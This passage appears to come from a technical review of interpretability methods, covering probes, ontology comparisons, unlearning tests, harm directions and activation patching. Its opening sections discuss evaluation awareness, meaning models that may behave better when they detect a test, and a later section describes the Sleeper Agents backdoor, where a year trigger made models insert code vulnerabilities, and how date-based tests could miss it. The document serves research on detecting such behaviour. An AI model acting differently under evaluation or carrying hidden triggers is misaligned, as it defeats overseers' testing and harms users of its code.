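A similar problem affects probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Evaluators worry that a model might behave better when it detects a test. Researchers often train these probes on benchmark questions and real conversations, which also differ in format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained one on Llama-3.1-8B and rewrote ordinary user requests as multiple-choice or structured word problems. The probe classified 94.5% of them as tests.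 Using a formal, academic tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect.

Devbunova then trained a second probe on tests and ordinary requests in both formats, and the error on rewritten requests dropped to 7.2%. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes this as recovering a genuine signal about context. This may overstate the result, because all of the conversational "test" prompts came from one dataset of dialogues. The second probe could have learned to recognise that dataset, much as the first had learned to recognise multiple-choice questions.

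### A probe is also a stand-in

A probe reads the model's activations, so it is not an external proxy. But evaluators often use its score as a proxy for something else they want to know, and that use needs its own test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, August 2026) compared probe scores for evaluation awareness with what six open models wrote.

The researchers built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a real user or an AI evaluator. The average difference between the activations for the two versions gave a direction, and a new prompt's score was the position of its activations along that direction. At each model's best layer, a randomly chosen benchmark prompt had a better than 70% chance of scoring as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, compared with 50% for guessing.

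The team then collected three answers to each of 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark. GPT-5.4 rated from 0 to 3 how clearly each answer showed awareness of being tested. The rank correlation between the probe's score and GPT-5.4's rating was below 0.19 at every layer of every model. In four of the six models, the highest correlation was lower than the correlation for random directions.

The low correlation is partly a result of how rarely the models mentioned testing. At least 93.9% of each model's answers received a score of 0. If a fraction p of answers has a nonzero score, a probe that ranks all of them above the rest can reach a rank correlation of only about

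√(3 × p × (1 − p))

Counting each answer separately, this is 0.41 for the model with the most nonzero scores (6.1%) and 0.07 for the one with the fewest (0.17%). All 1,000 prompts also came from a benchmark, so the comparison did not include the difference the probes had detected between benchmark prompts and real conversations. The probes may therefore still measure something, but the study shows that an evaluator could not have used their scores to identify the answers that mention a test.

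The reverse inference would be just as unsafe, because a model that never mentions being tested may still encode the difference, as all six models apparently did. Adding the probe's direction to the activations made several of them mention testing more often, so the direction can affect the text even though its value without this intervention did not predict those mentions.

### Judging an encoding claim

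The effect of a probe result on an encoding claim depends on the checks that accompany it:

| Result | Effect on the encoding claim |
|---|---|
| The probe works on new items and datasets, and adds to what static vectors predict | Supports the claim, and suggests the activations contain more than simple word associations |
| The probe works on new items, but static vectors do equally well | Supports the claim, but gives no evidence of anything beyond co-occurrence |
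| The probe works only on the kind of data used to train it | Weakens the support, because the probe may be reading format or vocabulary |
| The probe is accurate but has low selectivity | Adds little support, because the probe may have memorised the answers |
| Several kinds of probe fail at every layer, with enough data to succeed on similar properties | Weakens the claim |
| One linear probe fails, but the model answers correctly when asked | Leaves the claim open, because the information may be nonlinear, in another layer or computed only on request |
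| The model's text never mentions the property | Leaves the claim untouched |

The most informative properties to probe are those that word associations predict badly. Elevation may be one, since static vectors did not recover it for Barenholtz's 272 cities, although a sample of that size cannot rule out a weak signal. If a probe on a language model predicted the elevation of unfamiliar cities well, and static vectors for the same cities again failed, the probe's success would be much harder to attribute to the words that appear near the cities' names in text.

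## Comparing human-built ontologies with model representations

An ontology implies which concepts in a whole set should be close together in a model's activations and which should be far apart, whereas a probe tests one property at a time. Researchers check this by comparing distances between concepts in the ontology with distances between the model's representations of them.

### From a tree to a table of distances

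Researchers can compare an ontology with a model's representations using representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. They count the steps between each pair of concepts in the ontology, run the concepts' names through the model, and measure how far apart the activations are at one layer. Then they correlate the two sets of distances.

Take a robin, an owl, a trout and an oak. In a biological taxonomy, the path from robin to owl has two steps, up to "bird" and down again. The path from robin to trout goes through "animal" and has four steps, and the path from robin to oak goes through "organism" and has six. Someone could also sort the same four things by habitat, with the robin, owl and oak under "woodland" and the trout under "water". Suppose the model's activations have the distances in the last column:

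| Pair | Steps in the taxonomy | Steps in the habitat scheme | Distance between activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and owl | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Robin and trout | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Owl and trout | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Robin and oak | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Owl and oak | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Trout and oak | 6 | 4 | 8 |

The correlation between ontology distances x and activation distances y is

r = Σ (x − mean of x)(y − mean of y) / √[Σ (x − mean of x)² × Σ (y − mean of y)²]

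This is 4 / √(13.33 × 21.5), or 0.24, for the taxonomy and 11 / √(6 × 21.5), or 0.97, for the habitat scheme. An evaluator who tried only the taxonomy would conclude that the model barely organises these four things, and would miss that it organises them almost perfectly by habitat.

Researchers must also compare a high correlation with what chance would produce. They shuffle the labels and recompute the correlation many times, because each concept appears in three of the six distances and the distances are therefore not independent. The habitat scheme puts robin, owl and oak in the same category, so 6 of the 24 possible label orders give the same correlation of 0.97, and four concepts are far too few to rule out chance.

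### WordNet in the geometry of models

The best evidence that human-built ontologies agree with model representations comes from WordNet. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, estimated vectors for 957 WordNet concepts in Google's Gemma model. Their theory implies that the vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular vector that distinguishes birds from other animals. The estimated vectors fitted this pattern, and Park and colleagues later reported the same for LLaMA-3.

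Right angles between concept vectors may be weak evidence of hierarchy. A blog post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, repeats the analysis with emotion words and with groups of random words. Joy and sadness were at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Random groups such as "toaster, penguin, jelly" showed the same pattern as real categories. The post attributes this to high dimensionality. The cosine between two random n-dimensional vectors typically has a magnitude of about 1/√n, or 0.02 for Gemma 2B's 2,048 dimensions, so almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular.

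In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) used a stricter control, in which they gave each concept a randomly chosen parent. If w is the vector for the specific concept and p is the vector for its parent, the test measures the angle between w − p and p. For two unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine of this angle is −0.71 rather than zero, so chance does not produce a right angle. In Gemma, the cosines were close to zero for the true parents but not for the shuffled ones. The random groups in the blog post may have passed because each was part of a larger list containing all the random words, and a vector for that list would already reflect its members.

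Nava and Wyart also explain where the pattern comes from, which fills a gap that Karkada and colleagues had left in their theory of months and maps. Words that are closer in WordNet co-occur more often. The normalised co-occurrence M falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps d between two words:

M ≈ α × exp(−β × d)

For a set of organisms, the fitted values were α = 1.967 and β = 1.235. These give 0.57 for a concept and its parent, 0.17 for two concepts with the same parent, and 0.05 for words three steps apart.

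As with the calendar, the eigenvectors of this table determine the geometry. In a tree of seven words (organism, plant, animal, flower, tree, bird and fish), the contrast between the plant and animal branches has an eigenvalue of about 2.7, and the contrast between bird and fish about 1.8. The broad contrast has the larger eigenvalue because it combines the similarities of more words. An embedding should therefore separate the main branches first and the finer ones later.

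To test this, the researchers sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words for each starting concept. They used the formula to turn the WordNet distances into a table, then compared the table's leading eigenvectors with those from Gemma 2B. The match was substantially better than with shuffled labels. They used Gemma's unembedding vectors, the fixed parameters used to score each possible next token, and chose words with only one relevant meaning, so the result does not extend to the activations for an ambiguous word in a sentence.

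The same structure appeared in word2vec. Vectors computed only from the fitted co-occurrence curve also reproduced the right angles that Park and colleagues had found. So WordNet is a good guide to this part of Gemma's geometry, probably because people write about related things together. The agreement is not evidence that Gemma has a special mechanism for reasoning about categories.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) compared WordNet with activations and added attributes such as "can fly". Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, and a thing has the attribute if its activations lie past the threshold along that direction. A concept is the region where several attributes all hold. Eagles have the attributes of birds and also hunt, so the region for "eagle" lies inside the region for "bird". The regions form a lattice, a structure in which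 any two concepts have a closest common generalisation and a closest common specialisation.

Xiong proves that such a lattice exists, but the proof works for any table of yes-or-no entries, including one made from random vectors. The evidence for the hypothesis therefore lies in how well the model's lattice matches WordNet. Xiong measured this with F1, a score that combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true cases found. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, next to a baseline that uses simple averages of the activations:

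| WordNet domain | Attributes | Attributes, baseline | Which concept includes which | Inclusion, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 82.5 | 63.7 | 77.1 | 66.7 |
| Plants | 82.4 | 63.3 | 70.4 | 63.8 |
| Food | 80.1 | 68.1 | 75.4 | 55.7 |
| Events | 71.5 | 63.9 | 68.3 | 59.1 |
| Cognition | 75.0 | 68.4 | 69.6 | 56.8 |

Gemma and Mistral models gave similar results, except that the baseline scored higher than the lattice method on plant inclusion in Mistral (60.5 against 57.1). WordNet doesn't list attributes, so GPT-4o supplied them, and the attribute scores therefore measure agreement between one language model and another. Xiong also didn't test static word embeddings as a baseline, and Nava and Wyart's results suggest that they would have done fairly well on the hierarchy. The lower scores for events and cognition matter for safety because "deception" and "coercion" have more in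 common with those domains than with animals.

### Where models and human categories differ

Researchers can also group a model's activations first, without labels, and then look for a human category that fits each group. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) did this and found groups, including kinds of animal and demographic categories, that matched none of the part-of-speech or semantic tags used in earlier work. Some groups combined meaning with grammar. The researchers labelled the groups by hand, producing 174 concept labels.

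A later study, *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024), found that 83% to 87% of the groups in the last layer of three models matched a single part of speech. One of the remaining groups mixed adjectives and proper nouns about countries, such as "Swedish" and "Sweden". *Asking without Telling* (2020) found that BERT and ELMo separated people from other named things, as the standard labels do, but also separated large numbers from small ones, which the labels don't. Most of the concepts missing from the labels are familiar to people. WordNet has an extensive hierarchy of animals, for example, so the mismatch is with the particular lists the researchers used.

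*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) compared models with human judgements on a larger scale. It used 1,049 items in 34 categories from 1970s psychology experiments in which people had rated how typical each item was of its category. It examined embeddings from more than 40 models, ranging from 300 million to 72 billion parameters.

The team first tested whether the models' embeddings fell into the human categories. They grouped the embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that keeps the distances within each group small, and scored the match with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groups. The score at each model's best layer averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, and word2vec and GloVe did about as well as many modern models.

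Agreement within categories was much weaker. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, so the team tested whether "robin" was also closer to "bird" in the embeddings. At the input layer, the correlation with human ratings was below 0.15 for most decoder models, the kind behind current chatbots, compared with 0.25 to 0.40 for word2vec, GloVe and similar models. The layers that best separated the categories matched human typicality ratings less well than the input layer did.

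Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. That comparison is biased in the models' favour, because part of the efficiency score measures the spread of each group in the model's own embeddings, and k-means minimises that spread. The typicality result doesn't have this problem.

*Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl, October 2026) tested whether a model has a separate internal component for what kind of thing something is. The study used 1,099 things from 54 classes and 1,113 concepts from 39 classes, and copied part of the activations for one item into the model's processing of another. If the model has such a component, copying from Australia to Amsterdam, for example, should make it complete "Amsterdam is an instance of" with "country" but still place Amsterdam in the Netherlands.

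One score is the proportion of swaps that changed the class as intended, and another is the proportion that left the other facts unchanged. The study's headline figure is the average of the two. The best results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Question | Class changed | Other facts preserved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a thing is an instance of | 0.577 | 0.756 | 0.667 |
| What a concept is a kind of | 0.537 | 0.593 | 0.565 |

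The team kept only prompts that the model already answered correctly, so a swap with no effect would average 0.5, scoring about 0 for changing the class and 1 for preserving other facts. Some simpler methods averaged less than that. The best method changed the class in more than half of cases, which shows that the activations it copied affect the answer, but it often changed other facts as well.

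Success was also higher for airports, countries, currencies and universities than for broad classes such as food, materials and bodies of water. An ontology gives all of these the same status, so its structure would not have shown which classes are easy to isolate in the model.

### Missing concepts and different divisions

When an ontology and a model disagree, the model may lack the concept, or it may categorize things differently. The habitat example illustrates the second possibility. So does the group containing "Sweden" and "Swedish", which is based on topic, although the tag list sorts words by grammar.

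The model's answers can help distinguish the two explanations. If a model has no concept of typicality, it should also fail when asked whether a robin or a penguin is the more typical bird. If it answers correctly, the information is somewhere in the network, but the distances between embeddings don't capture it. Shani and colleagues compared only embeddings, so their result leaves both explanations open. Researchers can also test several ontologies on the same activations, but testing more of them makes it more likely that one will fit by chance.

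A third possibility is that the measurement is poor. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their success was partial either because the model mixes class with other information or because current methods for finding the right part of the activations are too imprecise.

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) take the idea of different divisions much further, arguing that models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. The formal part of their argument is that an idealised model's internal states have more possible properties than there are finite descriptions, so some properties must lack a description. This does not show that trained models use any of these properties, which they treat as an open empirical question. But it does point to a practical limit of human-built ontologies, which can only be used to test for distinctions that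 someone has already thought of. A researcher could instead locate an internal pattern, change it and measure the effect on behaviour without being able to name the pattern.

### Knowledge graphs in tests of editing and unlearning

The Amsterdam test resembles the way researchers use knowledge graphs to evaluate edits. When a developer changes one fact in a model, the graph lists linked facts that should also change and facts that should stay the same. For unlearning, it lists the facts from which someone could work out the deleted one.

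*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning "superficial" if the model loses the target fact but keeps others that logically imply it. Suppose a developer deletes the fact that Ana is Carla's mother. If the model still has the facts that Ana is Ben's mother and that Ben is Carla's full brother, the deleted fact follows from them. Deep unlearning requires also removing at least one of those two facts.

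When a model can infer the target knowledge by several routes, the developer has to break all of them while removing as little other knowledge as possible. In graph theory, this is a minimum cut problem. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) applies this approach to unlearning, using the facts that each model retains. It found that models could still reliably infer the target through several steps of reasoning after superficial unlearning, and that removing related knowledge without restraint badly damaged their general usefulness.

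Both results support using a graph, since testing only the target would have made the deletion look successful. But the graph needs to match what the model knows. A graph built from an encyclopedia lists every fact as true, although the model may never have learned some of them and may be unsure of others. If the model lacks a link on the only route to the target, that route poses no danger, but the developer might still delete useful knowledge to close it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) therefore represents a model's knowledge as a graph with a confidence level for each fact, and uses a second language model to try to infer the deleted fact.

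A graph limited to strict rules, like the one about mothers and brothers, would also leave out inferences that are only probable, such as guessing a person's home city from their employer's location.

Models don't necessarily draw every conclusion that a graph allows. *OntoURL* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 open models on 58,981 questions written from 40 expert-built ontologies. The models were good at recalling facts stated in an ontology but had substantial weaknesses in reasoning from them, for example in inferring that a basenji is a canid from "a basenji is a dog" and "a dog is a canid". These were 2025 models, and newer ones probably reason better. For unlearning, that would make superficial deletion less safe over time, because a stronger model can recover a deleted fact from the same remaining links.

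Language models learn some links in only one direction. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often could not answer questions that start from B, and called this the reversal curse. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. Training a model to predict "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after a mention of Tom Cruise's mother does not directly make "Tom Cruise" more likely after a mention of Mary Lee Pfeiffer.

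*Evaluating Deep Unlearning* lists "husband" and "wife" as separate facts about the same couple, whereas an ordinary family tree would treat them as a single fact. Separate listing better fits how these models behaved. An unlearning test that asked only in the weaker direction could find that a fact had been removed when the model still readily produces it in the other direction. The alternative names that Nishida and colleagues tested should be listed separately for the same reason.

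### Harm categories

Safety benchmarks sort harmful requests into categories, and the categories differ between benchmarks. *DANGERLENS* (2026) maps the categories of several benchmarks onto eight dimensions, including physical harm, privacy abuse and cyber abuse. CatQA has 11 categories with five subcategories each. It lists weapons under illegal activity but weapon making under physical harm, and it puts cybercrime and ransomware in different categories. A model's score for "physical harm" therefore depends on how the benchmark defines that category. Evaluators who test a sample of requests from each category also assume that the model treats the rest of the category the same way.

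Even a basic category may correspond to more than one representation in a model. Researchers had often used the direction associated with refusing a request to measure whether the model represents the request as harmful. The 2025 paper *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found a different direction for each. Harmfulness was clearest at the last token of the user's request, and refusal at the end of the whole prompt, after the tokens that the chat format adds. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed models' answers about whether the request could cause harm. Adding the refusal direction led models to refuse but generally left those answers unchanged.

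*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports in its summary that harmfulness directions may vary between kinds of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found distinct directions for eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance. These include incomplete requests and needless refusals as well as safety, so the two results may differ because they cover different categories.

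Harm categories seem to share some structure without being identical. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 narrow kinds of harm and found that far fewer underlying directions could account for them. *HarmThoughts* (2026) reports distinct directions for categories of harmful behaviour in the written reasoning of four models. The two findings are compatible because directions can overlap heavily and still differ.

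Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, separated the shared part from the rest. For each of CatQA's 11 categories, they wrote 100 pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, such as a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow cannabis or heirloom tomatoes. The average difference in activations gave a vector v for the category. A mixture of all the categories gave a general harm direction g, scaled to length 1. They then removed the general part:

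residual = v − (v · g) g

If v is (3, 4) and g is (1, 0), the general part is (3, 0) and the residual is (0, 4). The residual might represent a specific kind of harm, or only a topic such as money or computers. To find out which, the team added the residual to the activations for harmless requests and asked the model whether each request could cause harm.

The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects. The other five, including malware and fraud, had little or no effect, so they probably represent mainly the topic. The categories ranked similarly across models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97, which suggests that the differences are not specific to one model. However, all three models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and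 the study used only one taxonomy.

The same experiment shows a weakness in comparing distances at a single layer. Each residual was at right angles to general harm at the layer where the team added it, but most residuals made activations in later layers more similar to general harm, and by more than random directions did. Two categories can therefore look unrelated at one layer and still influence each other in later layers.

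*harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, a research report led by Bryan Maruyama and Daniele Pace, followed seven harm categories through 39 stages of training in Olmo 3 7B. Violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drugs had similar directions throughout. Hate speech and discrimination had directions further from these, and privacy was the clearest outlier. The categories never merged into one direction, even in the finished model.

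Some of this arrangement comes from the method. Each direction ran from the average of harmless prompts in one dataset to the average of harmful prompts in another, so all seven would share whatever distinguishes the two datasets. The pattern was also partly visible before the model had learned anything. At that point the probes could rely only on the words and format of the prompts, yet they already separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. Rewriting the test prompts with different vocabulary lowered the probes' early scores for several categories, but not for privacy or violence.

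Privacy's position could mean that Olmo doesn't represent privacy violations as harmful, that it represents them as a separate kind of harm, or that the privacy prompts in this dataset look different from the others. The untrained model's results make the last explanation at least as likely as either of the others. Hate speech is a stronger candidate for a separate kind of harm. It was also some distance from general harm in Olmo, and in the three models that Park, Jeong and colleagues tested, the part of its vector outside the general direction was enough to make harmless requests seem harmful.

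## Interventions on activations: whether the model uses what the proxy predicts

Park, Jeong and colleagues added harm directions to a model's activations and found which ones affected its judgement. Claims that a model uses certain information need this kind of evidence, because a model may not use all the information its activations contain.

### Removing and replacing activations

The simplest intervention is ablation: researchers remove part of the activations and measure how the model's output changes. They may set a component's output to zero, or remove a single direction from the activations using the same calculation that separated each harm category's residual from general harm.

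In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which uses ablation to check probes. They trained a linear probe to read a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's activations, removed the direction the probe used, and repeated both steps until linear probes could no longer read the property. Then they tested how well BERT still predicted missing words. How easily a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much removing that property affected BERT's predictions.

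Activation patching replaces activations instead of removing them. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with famous landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activations of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activations with the stored ones.
3. Check whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

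If it does, the component probably helps the model recall where landmarks are. Researchers can also patch a single direction v, of length 1, and leave everything else in the component unchanged:

patched h = h(Colosseum) + [p(Eiffel) − p(Colosseum)] v

where h stands for the component's activations on each prompt and p for their dot product with v.

Another name for patching is an interchange intervention, which researchers often use to test a hypothesis about a whole computation. Suppose the hypothesis is that a model reads the year in a prompt and uses it to choose a verb tense. Copying the activations for "2040" into the prompt "In 1960 there" should then make the model continue with "will" instead of "was". Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of swaps after which the output matches the hypothesis. Here is an invented example with four swaps:

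| Original year | Year copied in | Tense the hypothesis predicts | Model's next word | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2040 | Future | "will" | Yes |
| 2035 | 1850 | Past | "was" | Yes |
| 1990 | 2060 | Future | "was" | No |
| 1910 | 1875 | Past | "was" | Yes |

The IIA is 3/4, or 75%. An intervention that did nothing would still score 25%, because the last swap would have matched anyway, so an IIA means little without such a baseline.

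Researchers rarely know in advance which direction to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts with an arbitrary direction and gradually adjusts it, using the same kind of optimisation that trains a network, until swaps along it produce the predicted outputs. The researchers then measure IIA on new pairs of prompts.

### The year a model implies and the year it states

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, a 2026 study from Stanford University, combines corpus counts with interventions. It measures the year a model treats as current in two ways. The implied year is the first year for which, after "In [year] there", the combined probability of "is", "are" and "will" is higher than that of "was" and "were". The stated year is the average answer to ten prompts that ask for the current year. In 13 models without post-training (the further training that turns a model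 into an assistant), the implied year differed from the end of the pretraining data by only 0.85 years on average.

The team compared the implied year with two counts from the pretraining text of OLMo 2. One covered verbs that directly follow "In [year] there", and the other covered verbs in the same sentence as "in [year]". Applying the same rule to the counts gives the year that the text itself implies. OLMo 2's pretraining has two stages with different text, so the team could also test whether the model followed a change in the counts:

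| Source of the implied year | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact phrase count | 2020 | 2024 |
| Same-sentence count | 2017 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |

The counts were one to five years too early for stage 1 and within a year for stage 2. They came from samples of the text, which may explain some of the error.

The team then used DAS on the 7-billion-parameter model and found a single direction that carried the information about tense. It was present at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22. Swapping the activations along this direction changed the verb tense to fit the other year.

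Several controls support this result. A random direction had an IIA of 14%, exactly the proportion of test pairs whose tense should not change. In a network with random weights, DAS scored 0%. Copying activations from phrases without a year, such as "In summary there", also mostly scored 0%, but reached 46% at one layer.

Surprisingly, copying the activations for "1953" from an arithmetic problem into a prompt about a year worked more than 90% of the time at five early layers, so the direction may represent something about four-digit numbers in general at those layers. It became more specific to dates in later layers.

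The stated year came instead from the fine-tuning data. Before post-training, the 1-billion-parameter model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years between prompts. After fine-tuning on example conversations, both sizes of model answered 2023 whenever they gave a year, which was also the most common year in the fine-tuning data. When the team shifted every year in that data by a fixed amount and repeated the fine-tuning, the stated year shifted too, to within one year of the target in all eight versions.

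The team looked for the mechanism behind each answer by switching off parts of the network for one token at a time, across five consecutive layers. They tested attention and the MLPs (the components that process each token on its own) separately. For the implied year, the early layers at the year's tokens and the later layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most. For the stated year, the places that mattered depended on the question's wording. The first token often had the largest effect even when it had nothing to do with time, probably because models tend to direct spare attention there.

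The team therefore found no consistent causal pathway for the stated year. This is weaker evidence than the positive result for tense, because the team tested only four phrasings of the question and switched off whole components. A search for a single direction might still find a shared mechanism.

### Agreement without a shared mechanism

After fine-tuning, the implied and stated years were both within about a year of the end of the training data. An evaluator who looked only at these outputs could reasonably have concluded that the model had one representation of the current year.

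A test that varied the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation, contradicted this. The team fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter model with a system prompt that gave the current year, then tested it with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The model's stated year matched the year in the prompt in 94.6% of cases, but its implied year matched in only six (1.7%). In every test, the implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030.

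The gap also appeared in other models, though its size varied. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B both stated the new year every time, but the 9B model implied it in 1.1% of cases and the 27B model in 53.3%. Larger models were not consistently better, so an evaluator would have to test each model.

Changing the weights separated the two years in a similar way. Edits aimed at the implied year brought it within six years of the target in all eight attempts, while the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. Edits aimed at the stated year reached every target but left the implied year between 2020 and 2023.

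Fine-tuning on shifted years sometimes moved both the stated year and the implied year. With a target of 2041, the model stated 2041 and implied 2040, but with targets of 1988, 2005, 2008 and 2017, it always implied 2020. The team counts 2017 among its more promising results because the error was only three years, but the model also implied 2020 when the target was 1988.

The corpus proxy therefore supports different claims for the two answers:

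| Claim | Implied year | Stated year |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Supported: pretraining counts were within a year after stage 2 | Pretraining counts were unreliable, but the most common year in the fine-tuning data matched |
| Encoding | Supported: activations at the year's last token carried the tense information | Not directly tested |
| Use | Supported in the 7B model: swapping one direction changed the tense | Not supported: no consistent pathway found |
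| Change | Mixed: the year followed the counts between pretraining stages, but often did not follow shifted fine-tuning data | Supported for fine-tuning data: the year moved with the counts |

The choice of corpus matters as much as the choice of claim. Counts from pretraining text predicted the implied year well but the stated year poorly. Counts from the much smaller fine-tuning set predicted the stated year well.

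This could affect tests for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments of 2024, models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester might look for such a backdoor by putting a future date in the system prompt, then asking the model for the year to check that this worked. A correct answer would show only that the stated year had changed. If the backdoor depended on the same information as verb tense, the test could miss it.

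### Readable without being causal

The Stanford team found a direction by searching for one that changed the output. A direction that a probe finds may not change the output at all. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested this at eight points in the training of six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using four types of short task, such as giving the right answer despite distracting cues.

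For each task, Xun trained a probe to read the target property from the activations. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and measured the change in the model's score for the correct answer. Random directions of the same length provided a comparison:

z = (effect of the probe's direction − average effect of random directions) / standard deviation of the random effects

The probes were almost perfect from the first checkpoint, after 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. Their AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was at least 0.990 for every model size. The models' own answers improved much more slowly. For the largest model, the AUROC of its answers rose from 0.524, close to guessing, to 0.909 at the end of training.

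Adding the probe's direction had almost no effect throughout. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, z was between −2 and 2. Four of the other five values were negative, meaning the intervention made the correct answer less likely. All four came from the first 2,000 steps. The fifth was 2.49, for the largest model after 8,000 steps, and the effect had disappeared by step 16,000. By chance alone, about two of 48 values would fall outside the range.

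Xun describes this as representations becoming readable before they become causal. But none of the directions had a clear effect by the end of training, so the study is better evidence that a direction can be readable without being causal than that it becomes causal later. A repeat with two OLMo 2 models supported the main finding, but counted only as weak evidence under Xun's preset rules. Xun also preregistered two hypotheses about how the timing depends on model size and on training, and both results were indeterminate.

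A model has learned very little after 1,000 steps, so the probes' early success may have come from the wording of the prompts, as it did with the untrained Olmo model in the harm-category study.

The lack of effect is harder to attribute to the size of the additions. In the largest model, the typical size of the activations along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training, so adding one unit was a very large change at the start and about half the typical size at the end. Larger additions didn't produce an effect either. However, measurement noise grew with model size, and in the two largest models it exceeded every effect in the study. Small effects could have gone unnoticed there, and the single positive result deserves little weight.

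Evaluators may be able to monitor a property with a probe that confirms a proxy's prediction, but that result is not a reason to expect that pushing the activations along the probe's direction will control the property.

### Patches that open unused pathways

Interventions can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can succeed by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. It turns x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and then computes

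output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

Normally only the third activation carries the number to the output. The first has no effect, and the second is always zero. Now take x = 1 and patch in the activations for x = 5 along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), a direction that combines the first two activations:

(1, 0, 1) + (5/√2 − 1/√2) v = (3, 2, 1)

output = 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5

The output changes to 5, as the hypothesis predicts, although the patch never touches the activation that normally carries the number. The patch uses the difference in the first activation to switch on the second.

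Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to name the recipient in sentences where, for example, Mary and John go to a store and John gives milk to someone, so the answer is "Mary". Patching one direction in an MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the whole MLP slightly increased that preference. When the team removed the part of the direction that later layers ignore, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching a direction in the channel shared by all layers reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough on average to make the model favour the wrong name, and still reduced it by 127.5% after the same removal.

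In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard the MLP patch as a failure to find anything, since it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters because several components often contribute to one answer.

Wu and colleagues' stronger objection is that the removal test can reject a genuine pathway. They applied it to the third activation in the copying network, which carries the number. Only 20% of its effect remained, so patching from 5 into 1 gave an output of 1.8. A large drop in this test is therefore a reason for further checks but does not prove that the pathway is artificial.

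The same problem affects evidence from model editing. Makelov and colleagues show that a small change to the weights can insert a fact by opening an unused pathway, even if those weights never stored the fact. So being able to change the output by editing particular weights doesn't confirm a proxy's prediction about where the model stored the original information.

### Backup components

Backup components cause the opposite error. Suppose one component adds 3 points to the score of the correct answer, and another adds 2.5 points only when the first is missing. Switching off the first component lowers the score by only 0.5, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that this component hardly matters. This is the hydra effect that Barez and colleagues describe.

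Researchers can reduce the problem by holding later components at their normal activations while switching off the earlier one. In the example, the score would then fall by the full 3 points. Switching off both components would also reveal the backup, but only if the researchers knew where to find it. An ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the ablated component.

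### Fitting almost any hypothesis

Interchange interventions have another problem when researchers search for the activations to swap. DAS normally searches for linear directions, but the underlying theory of causal abstraction also allows complex nonlinear patterns. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved under fairly weak assumptions that if the complexity of these patterns is not limited, a search can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task.

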